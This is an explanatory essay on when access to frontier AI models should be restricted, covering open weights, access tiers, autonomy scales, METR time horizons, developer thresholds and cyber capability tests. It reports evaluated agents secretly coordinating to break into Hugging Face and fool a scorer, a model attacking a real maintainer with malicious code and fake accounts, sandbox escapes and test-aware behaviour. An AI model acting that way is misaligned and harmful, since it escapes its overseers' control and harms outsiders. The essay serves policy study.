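# When should access to a powerful AI model be restricted, and who should decide?

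## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI model?

Restricting access to an AI model means limiting who can use it, what they can do with it, or both. A model is generally available when anyone who accepts the terms and pays can use it. The dispute over restrictions is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. General-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. In 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI offered some of their most capable versions only to customers they had vetted, and the US government began to impose its own limits.

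### Hosted models and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A model is hosted if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet, either through an app or from other software through an application programming interface (API). A model has open weights if the developer publishes them for download. People often call open-weight models "open source", but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data.

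Using hosting as a safety measure is called structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) divides the host's controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what and how much. For example, a developer that does not want its model giving medical diagnoses could turn away customers who want it for diagnosis, instead of removing medical text from the training data. A host can also monitor how customers use the model, cap their requests, cut off those who break the rules, change the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from altering or copying the model. Without them, the use controls would not last, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer taught it to refuse.

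Shevlane doubted that a developer could get the same result as hosting by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose remarks were often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not get the chatbot to talk without that code, but once they found a substitute online, they had the complete chatbot, which still made offensive remarks. Hosting avoids this problem because customers can use the model without having the information needed to rebuild it.

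Publishing the weights gives up nearly all of these controls. The safeguards on a hosted model usually combine refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, with filters and monitoring. The host's filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't cover copies run elsewhere. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose. A host can fix a flaw for everybody at once, while a developer of open weights can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already saved. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a developer can open a closed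 model at any later date but can never close an open one.

In practice the contrast is less sharp. Running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of hardware and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the added misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Controls on hosted models can also fail. Users still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and a thief who copied the weights would escape every control at once. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of that kind, but weights have leaked. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and according to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days later.

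Open weights also have benefits that hosted access can only partly match. Outside researchers can study the model's internals, organisations with sensitive data can run it on their own machines, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it. Analysts weighing these benefits against the danger often consider marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with other tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount.

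### The range of access

Solaiman placed releases on a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale of seven. Both scales mainly track how much of the system the developer hands over. But in most of the restrictions of 2026, the model stays on the server, and the restrictions differ in who may send it requests. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) distinguishes between which parts of a model a developer shares, what people may do with those parts (query them, inspect them, retrain them), and which groups get permission.

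At the most closed level, only the developer's own staff use the model. Google's laboratory DeepMind announced its language model Gopher on these terms, and nobody outside could try it. A government preview lets state agencies examine a model before anyone else outside the company. The US executive order of June 2026 provides for a nominally voluntary preview. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that a classified threshold determines which models qualify. The order calls these "covered frontier models", and it calls the organisations that may use them after the government but before the public "trusted partners".

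Vetted access is limited to customers whose identity, purpose or security has been checked. OpenAI offers it for cybersecurity work through a programme called Daybreak. Applicants supply extra identification and describe their professional use, though OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Identity-checked access requires customers to prove who they are, but not to justify what they want to do. OpenAI announced a check like this in 2025 for organisations that wanted its latest models, and Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that developers would have to show government-issued photo ID. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check covered the organisation and not its individual users.

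The next level is general availability, followed by open weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A developer can use several levels at once, each of which is then called an access tier. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale in September 2026 while limiting Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

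The levels do not follow a strict order. A third-party evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer that tests a model or audits its controls, may need deeper access than any paying customer has, even while the public cannot use the model at all. An option more restrictive than the lowest level is not to build or deploy a system at all. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) includes a ceiling on capability above which nobody should do either under any access rules.

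### What a restriction can fall on

A developer can restrict access to a whole model or to one of its functions. In 2026, Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos Preview for selected organisations, so outside researchers had to use public models instead, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). When Shevlane described Google's image-analysis service, it could recognise only the faces of a particular set of celebrities, and Google restricted who could use that function.

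In its June 2026 release, Anthropic restricted access by varying the safeguards on a single model. Claude Fable 5, which went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, are the same underlying model. When a Fable user asks about certain topics, a less capable model answers instead. For Mythos users, Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas. Anthropic had tuned the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, and it reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most members of the public would therefore seldom notice the restriction, but a security researcher might encounter it often.

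Within days, on 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. RUSI recounts that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying, so an order restricting some users temporarily restricted the models altogether.

Finally, a restriction can apply to actions. This matters most for AI agents, systems that use tools and pursue goals with little or no human oversight. According to *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an assessment of what an agent can do should inform how much autonomy people allow it, but should not decide this by itself. For example, a company might have a coding agent that can change live software, but permit it only to draft changes for an engineer to approve.

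### Three reasons to restrict

Discussions of "powerful AI" often conflate capability, autonomy and power, which call for different remedies. Capability is what a model can do when asked, whether or not it acts on its own. Autonomy is how far a system plans and acts without a person approving each step. Power is the advantage or control that people and institutions gain by holding access to a model. A model that writes a working cyberattack on request and then waits for its next instruction has a dangerous capability but very little autonomy. One common measure of progress, the time horizon, is the length of tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It is relevant to how long a system could usefully work alone, but not to whether anyone should let it.

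One reason to restrict access is that people may misuse a capable model. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. They also report that several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Vetting users is meant to keep these capabilities from the people most likely to abuse them.

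Another reason to restrict access is that the system may do harm nobody asked for. Agents raise this risk because they can act before a person has time to step in. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Checking customers helps much less here, because an honest customer's agent can cause such harm too. Keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the danger either, because developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open weights because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it worse than proprietary release does. A company that hosts a model can at least switch off its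 own service, however. Limits on what an agent may do seem to suit this risk better than limits on who may buy it.

The remaining reason is that access may give its holders too much power. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) examines the disparities in power and opportunity that could follow when some people have AI agents and others have worse ones or none. Concern about power could justify denying access to a government that wants AI for political repression, which is Shevlane's example. But every refusal also leaves fewer people with access, and Kembery and colleagues count a more unequal distribution of decision-making power among the possible consequences of getting access wrong.

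### From GPT-2 to the vetted releases of 2026

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the abuses the company feared, including fake news, impersonation and phishing, and the company published only a much smaller version of the model. In May it adopted what it called staged release, under which it would publish increasingly large versions over time so that people could study each one before the next came out. MIT Technology Review put the first version at 8% of full size and the next at roughly a quarter. OpenAI gave selected partners in AI and security research early access to the largest versions.

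OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, and this small gap made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That could mean that the delay helped, or that the model was never dangerous enough to need it. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated outsiders could build a copy anyway.

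Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access. Limiting the model's size was a crude control, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just harmful tasks. Users could also modify the versions they downloaded. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its servers and approved the applications that others built on it. It treated some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

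The vetted releases of 2026 follow the example of GPT-3 more closely than that of GPT-2. When Anthropic first previewed its Mythos-class models, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI likewise gave unrestricted use of its cyber models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. RUSI sees these releases as the consolidation of an old practice, except that in 2019 the discussion was about shared standards, whereas now each company improvises its own access tiers while governments try to regain some control.

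Two questions remain. The first is what the criteria for a restriction should be. A developer or a state could set a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which a stated restriction or safeguard is required, or it could consider autonomy, marginal risk, or what those denied access would lose. The second is whether companies should keep setting the criteria themselves, or whether governments or independent bodies should. Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access would centralise power in developers' hands, and replied that governments could regulate decisions about access or that independent bodies could set the standards.

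## How is autonomy measured, and does it justify limiting a model to vetted customers?

Restricting a model because of its autonomy requires a way to measure autonomy, and researchers have two. Ordinal scales rank a system by how much it does without a person's approval. The time horizon is the length, in hours, of the longest tasks a model completes half the time. A system can rank high on one measure and low on the other, so a rule that confuses them could restrict the wrong systems.

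### Scales of autonomy

Engineers graded levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents that a company builds for its own use, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Regulators and car makers use a similar scale for driving automation.

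In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain apply the idea to access. They grade a system's autonomy from 0 to 4 and use the grade to help decide which of three proposed tiers it belongs in. Anyone could use a Tier 1 system, even anonymously. Tier 2 would add registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use Tier 3, and the host would log what they did.

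A bookkeeping assistant can illustrate the levels of autonomy. At level 0 it only responds to direct prompts, such as a question about how to reconcile an account. At level 1 it can use a tool within a single turn, for example to look up a bank balance, if a person confirms. At level 2 it carries out a plan of several steps and stops at checkpoints for a person to approve. At level 3 it works for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions, and might pay suppliers for a month without asking. At level 4 it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment.

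Toh and Jain drew on a 2023 scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, but changed what it grades. A third scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng and colleagues, describes the user's role instead of the system's. Levels in the same row of the table have the same number but are not equivalent.

| Level | Toh and Jain: what the system does | Morris and colleagues: role of the AI | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*: role of the user |
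|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Responds to direct prompts | No AI | – |
| 1 | Uses tools in one turn, with confirmation | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Follows multi-step plans, with checkpoints | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Works for long periods with delegated authority | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | Acquires resources, starts agents, changes its deployment | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | – | Agent | Observer |

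Morris and colleagues grade the working relationship between a person and an AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compiles such criteria, describes their level 3 as a partnership of equals and their level 4 as one in which the AI leads while the person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks. A tutoring program that ran the whole lesson but could not spend money or alter a file would rank high on this scale and near the bottom of Toh and Jain's. Toh and Jain's scale is better suited to decisions about access, because how much damage a system can do depends largely on its authority over the outside world.

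All three scales grade a system in use, but developers usually sell models. The same model can operate at level 0 in a chat window and at level 3 in a coding tool that a customer has connected to live software. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. If they are right, a model offered through an API has no autonomy level of its own, only a maximum level at which customers could run it. That maximum rises with capability, so a rule that restricted every model by its maximum level would mostly be a rule about capability.

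### The highest-axis rule

Autonomy is one of four axes in Toh and Jain's scheme. The others are capability, the consequences of failure in the field where people use the system, and a combined measure of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. Each axis points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

Here $C$ stands for capability, $A$ for autonomy, $D$ for domain and $S$ for usage and safety. Suppose an agent's test results would put it in Tier 2 but it works at autonomy level 3. Toh and Jain say that levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3. If the autonomy axis does indicate Tier 3, lower scores on the other axes can't lower the agent's tier, and it would be available only to vetted organisations.

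The rule has an advantage over an average, which would let a good score on one axis hide a bad one on another. It also makes the scheme harder to game. A declared purpose can raise the tier but never lower it, so a developer gains nothing by labeling a powerful agent "educational."

Toh and Jain count autonomy because it "multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction". That is a good reason, but it doesn't support taking a maximum, because a tiny harm multiplied by a large number can still be small. An agent that reorders a household's groceries for months has delegated authority over outside actions, so the rule would push it towards the tier meant for defence and critical infrastructure. The paper also contains a better formula, which defines the widest permissible access as the widest at which expected risk stays below a limit a regulator sets. Expected risk is a joint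 function of capability, autonomy, domain and the strength of control, so autonomy could matter a great deal for a model that can break into computers and very little for one that can't.

The top of the scale also covers products that already exist. Starting other agents is enough to reach level 4, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions that the company trains and deploys systems in which several agents work together on a task. A regulator who applied this criterion literally in late 2026 would restrict ordinary office software to vetted customers, though delegation to other agents was perhaps a natural marker of extreme autonomy when people first drew up such lists.

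### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, uses a different measure, based on how long tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt a set of self-contained tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

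An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. In its simplest form the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%.

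An agent with a two-hour horizon may consistently complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

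In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By spring 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It reported that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

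The 27 hours measure the difficulty of a task, and METR rejects reading them as the time an agent can safely or usefully run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a short horizon can also work for a long time, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent with a horizon of minutes could therefore answer a company's email all year, with full authority to issue refunds. It would rank at level 3 on Toh and Jain's scale, while a model with a 27-hour horizon that only drafted code for an engineer to approve would rank no higher than level 2.

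The tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they don't require the background knowledge that an employee picks up over months. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and considerably worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between fields, so a regulator who cares about biology or persuasion learns little from a horizon in software.

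### What happens to a limit stated in hours

Suppose that in November 2026 a government had restricted any model with a horizon above 27 hours. If the reported trend continued, the horizon after $m$ months would be

$$H(m) = 27 \times 2^{m/3.6}$$

Twelve months is three and a third doublings, which multiplies the horizon by about ten, to roughly 272 hours. This extrapolation is not a METR forecast, but it shows how quickly a fixed limit would go from covering only the best models to covering nearly all of them. A higher limit would not last long either, since on the same trend the leading public model would pass 100 hours after about seven months and 1,000 hours after about 19.

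The trend could slow. In January, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for the longer record going back to GPT-2. At that pace, 27 hours would become about 98 in a year, and the limit would still be far behind the frontier.

Forecasters have found the recent pace of AI progress hard to predict. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Only weeks later, in March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisited that guess, which already looked much too low given an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could not have settled whether a model was over a 27-hour limit. November's 27 hours turned out to be close to Cotra's original guess. The 12-hour and 27-hour estimates come from different sets of tasks, so the difference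 between them can't simply be treated as progress, and a law that set a limit in hours would also have to specify the tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how far the figures depend on METR's choices by allowing for failed attempts by people and for uncertain estimates of how long tasks take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. The regulator would therefore know roughly when models in general will cross the line, but could still be wrong about whether a particular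 model has crossed it.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian questions whether equal multiples of a time horizon represent equal gains in ability. Using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The number of hours also doesn't show when a model becomes dangerous. Somebody would have to establish that separately, for instance by testing whether models with long horizons can complete a cyberattack, and could then base the rule on that ability rather than on hours.

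### What the developers' own thresholds trigger

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The checkpoint called for closer testing and better security, but not for limiting which customers could use the model.

The large developers have since focused on a more specific worry, that AI could speed up AI research so much that nobody can keep safeguards up to date. Under the company frameworks, as Toh and Jain describe them, models that reach capability thresholds get stronger security and deployment controls. For AI research, the 2025 versions focus almost entirely on security and internal controls.

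| Framework | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company | Stronger protection of the weights, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI causes two years of scaling, at the average pace of 2018–2024, to happen in one | Still stronger protection of the weights, and probably another written case |
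| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical") | AI research is fully automated, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Use of the AI speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Protection of the weights, and a safety review that also covers large internal deployments |
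| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI can automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Stronger protection of the weights, and the same kind of review |

None of these thresholds requires a company to vet its customers, though a company could decide on a narrower release in a particular case after a safety review. The companies treated other forms of autonomy similarly. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a subject for research, without a full threshold. Google DeepMind set an exploratory threshold for reasoning that could help a model undermine human control, and proposed automated monitoring of that reasoning. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, so the 2025 wording in the table shows its earlier approach, not its present rule.

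The omission makes sense because the harm would start mostly inside the company that owns the model, which could use it to accelerate AI research whether or not customers had access. Another group could do the same if it stole the weights, which explains the emphasis on security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a different kind of limit, a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

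These thresholds are no longer remote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the effect from inside the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic's higher 2025 threshold also described a doubling, but the comparison is loose because the company used an earlier baseline and measured computing power instead of capability. A doubling is well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's critical threshold.

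Measuring a model's autonomy is only useful if someone has decided what to do about the result, and AI companies' safety frameworks contain little detail on this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" and said that companies typically described open research questions instead of actual measures. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company sets its threshold at "severe" risk without defining "severe", it decides afterwards whether the threshold has been crossed.

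### When the customer is honest

The best argument for vetting customers because a model is autonomous is that autonomy makes misuse easier. A criminal using a chatbot still has to do most of the work, whereas one using a capable agent only has to give it a goal. If agents can also organise themselves, a single account could do the work of a large team. Vetting makes it harder for criminals to get an account. This argument is hard to rebut when a highly autonomous model also has a dangerous capability, because a lack of skill or patience no longer holds attackers back.

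Events in July 2026 gave an idea of how much labour that could be. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models. After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. By dividing up the work, they achieved results that none could have achieved alone.

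But no criminal had told the models to do this, and no customer was involved. OpenAI (2026) said that the most capable model in the incident was an internal prototype it had never intended to release, and that it had left off the usual deployment safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The prototype was already restricted to in-house use, so vetting customers would have made no difference.

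The attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, as the agents looked for ways to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the evaluation. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside their task, but took part anyway.

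An honest customer could create some of these conditions by accident, since anyone can give an agent an unsolvable problem and tell it to keep trying. Other conditions were unusual, because the evaluation asked for hacking and the agents most involved used an enormous amount of reasoning. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do anything similar. It does show a weakness in grading autonomy by what a designer permits. OpenAI had given these agents separate workspaces and no direct internet access, which suggests a modest level on Toh and Jain's scale. But the agents acquired resources, recruited one another and altered the systems they ran on, which is level 4.

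A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, comes closer to the case of the honest customer. In July it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Few organisations would do better in a vetting process than the institute, yet its good faith did not stop the model from acting against a stranger.

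Changes to the model appear to have done more. Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain an agent's actions. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. To achieve the same reduction by vetting alone, a developer would have to cut agent runs to about a thirteenth of their number. Opus 5.5, which is outside the Mythos line that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners, scored 3.3%, so this measure does not justify vetting customers for Mythos 5.2 but not for Opus 5.5.

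The percentages come from scenarios built to tempt the model, so they don't measure how often it misbehaves in normal use. Mythos 5.2 more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models that can recognise a test may hide dangerous behaviour during it. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the model recognising tests and behaving better in them.

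### What vetting can still do

Supporters of vetting can reasonably reply that even if an agent is just as likely to misbehave for a vetted customer, a hundred vetted customers will run fewer agents than a hundred million members of the public. A contract can require vetted customers to supervise their agents and report anything odd. Toh and Jain add that someone is then accountable for every use, and the host can still withdraw the service. A limited release can also serve as a trial that reveals failures while few people depend on the model.

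Fewer runs mean fewer chances for something to go wrong, which is useful when a model is new. It is less certain how much supervision adds. OpenAI knows its models as well as anyone, yet it missed the significance of what they were doing. By OpenAI's account, the first message between agents dates from 12 May, and a team noticed some of the activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what it meant. The large-scale intrusion into Hugging Face began around 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July then led the company to discover that its agents were responsible.

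A bank or a hospital would probably be worse at noticing trouble. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to examine, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A vetted customer with a few hundred agents would face a similar problem every week. Access can be withdrawn quickly, but only after somebody has noticed the trouble.

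Vetted users of Mythos 5 currently have fewer safeguards than public users of Fable 5. This makes sense if the danger is a malicious user, because a security researcher needs answers that a stranger should not get. But it may be counterproductive for harm that nobody asked for, because some vetted customers run infrastructure that many other people depend on. There are fewer vetted customers, but each failure could do more damage. A company that cites autonomy as its reason for vetting would need to show that its vetted customers not only have better intentions than the public but also contain the model better.

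### Limiting the agent instead

The alternative to limiting a model to vetted customers is to let more people use it and restrict what it can do for them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* pairs each level with the controls it needs. When the user and agent work as collaborators, the user must be able to take over at any point. When the agent does most of the planning and consults the user, the user needs a way to give detailed feedback, not just an approve button. When the user acts as an approver, the agent should ask before it does anything consequential, but the paper leaves open how it would recognise a consequential action that the user had not listed in advance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the same levels inside a company and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

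*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) goes further and opposes the highest level of autonomy for everyone. On its scale, autonomy rises as the user contributes less and the developer writes less of the code that determines what happens, and the paper argues that the risk to people rises too. On that view, a fully autonomous agent should not be sold even to a trustworthy buyer. The UK institute's experience gives the argument some support, but it would also rule out uses in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

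In several respects, limits on what the agent can do address the problem better than limits on who can use it. They apply to honest and dishonest users alike, and can cover a developer's own staff. They can also be specific. For example, the bookkeeping assistant could prepare every payment but send none above a certain amount, and a small firm could use it without proving its credentials. But these limits make agents less useful, since people buy them largely to avoid approving each step. A person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day may also stop reading them.

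The great weakness of these limits is that a capable model may get around them. OpenAI's agents were under such limits in July, and OpenAI says they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting program. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Vetting has one advantage here, because a person without an account has no agent to run. When nobody trusts a model's containment, keeping the number of users small is a cruder protection, but it doesn't depend on the model staying within its limits.

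Limiting a model to vetted customers is still a weak protection, because those customers use the same model with the same untrusted containment. OpenAI's response to the break-in mostly concerned the agents and their surroundings. The company promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, more monitoring of the models' reasoning, and stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development. It also gave Hugging Face, the victim, access to its models through its vetted cybersecurity programme to help improve Hugging Face's defences. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and closed it to its own researchers, rather than looking for a smaller or more trustworthy group to use it.

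## What level of dangerous capability has led to restricted access?

For most of the vetted releases of 2026, developers justified restricting access by citing the models' ability to help people break into computers or, in some cases, make biological weapons, rather than the models' autonomy. They had test results each time, but they seldom restricted a model because it had crossed a capability threshold they had published beforehand.

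### The tests behind Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme for defensive work called Project Glasswing. The company was most worried about exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is working code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that an attacker needs both. Anthropic's previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit them by itself.

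*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how often two models could exploit flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had fixed in the next version. Each model had to turn a known crash into a working exploit. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the Firefox test had 250 trials, and nearly all of the model's 181 successes relied on the same two bugs. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a Firefox user's computer.

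In a broader test of roughly a thousand open-source projects, Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash a model could cause in each program, from 1 for a basic crash to 5 for complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

The team also gave the model programs' source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked it to find unknown vulnerabilities and left it to work. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old bug that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The team ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, at a total cost of less than $20,000. Across all the software it examined, the model reported thousands of vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical in severity. Human contractors reviewed 198 of its reports and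 agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

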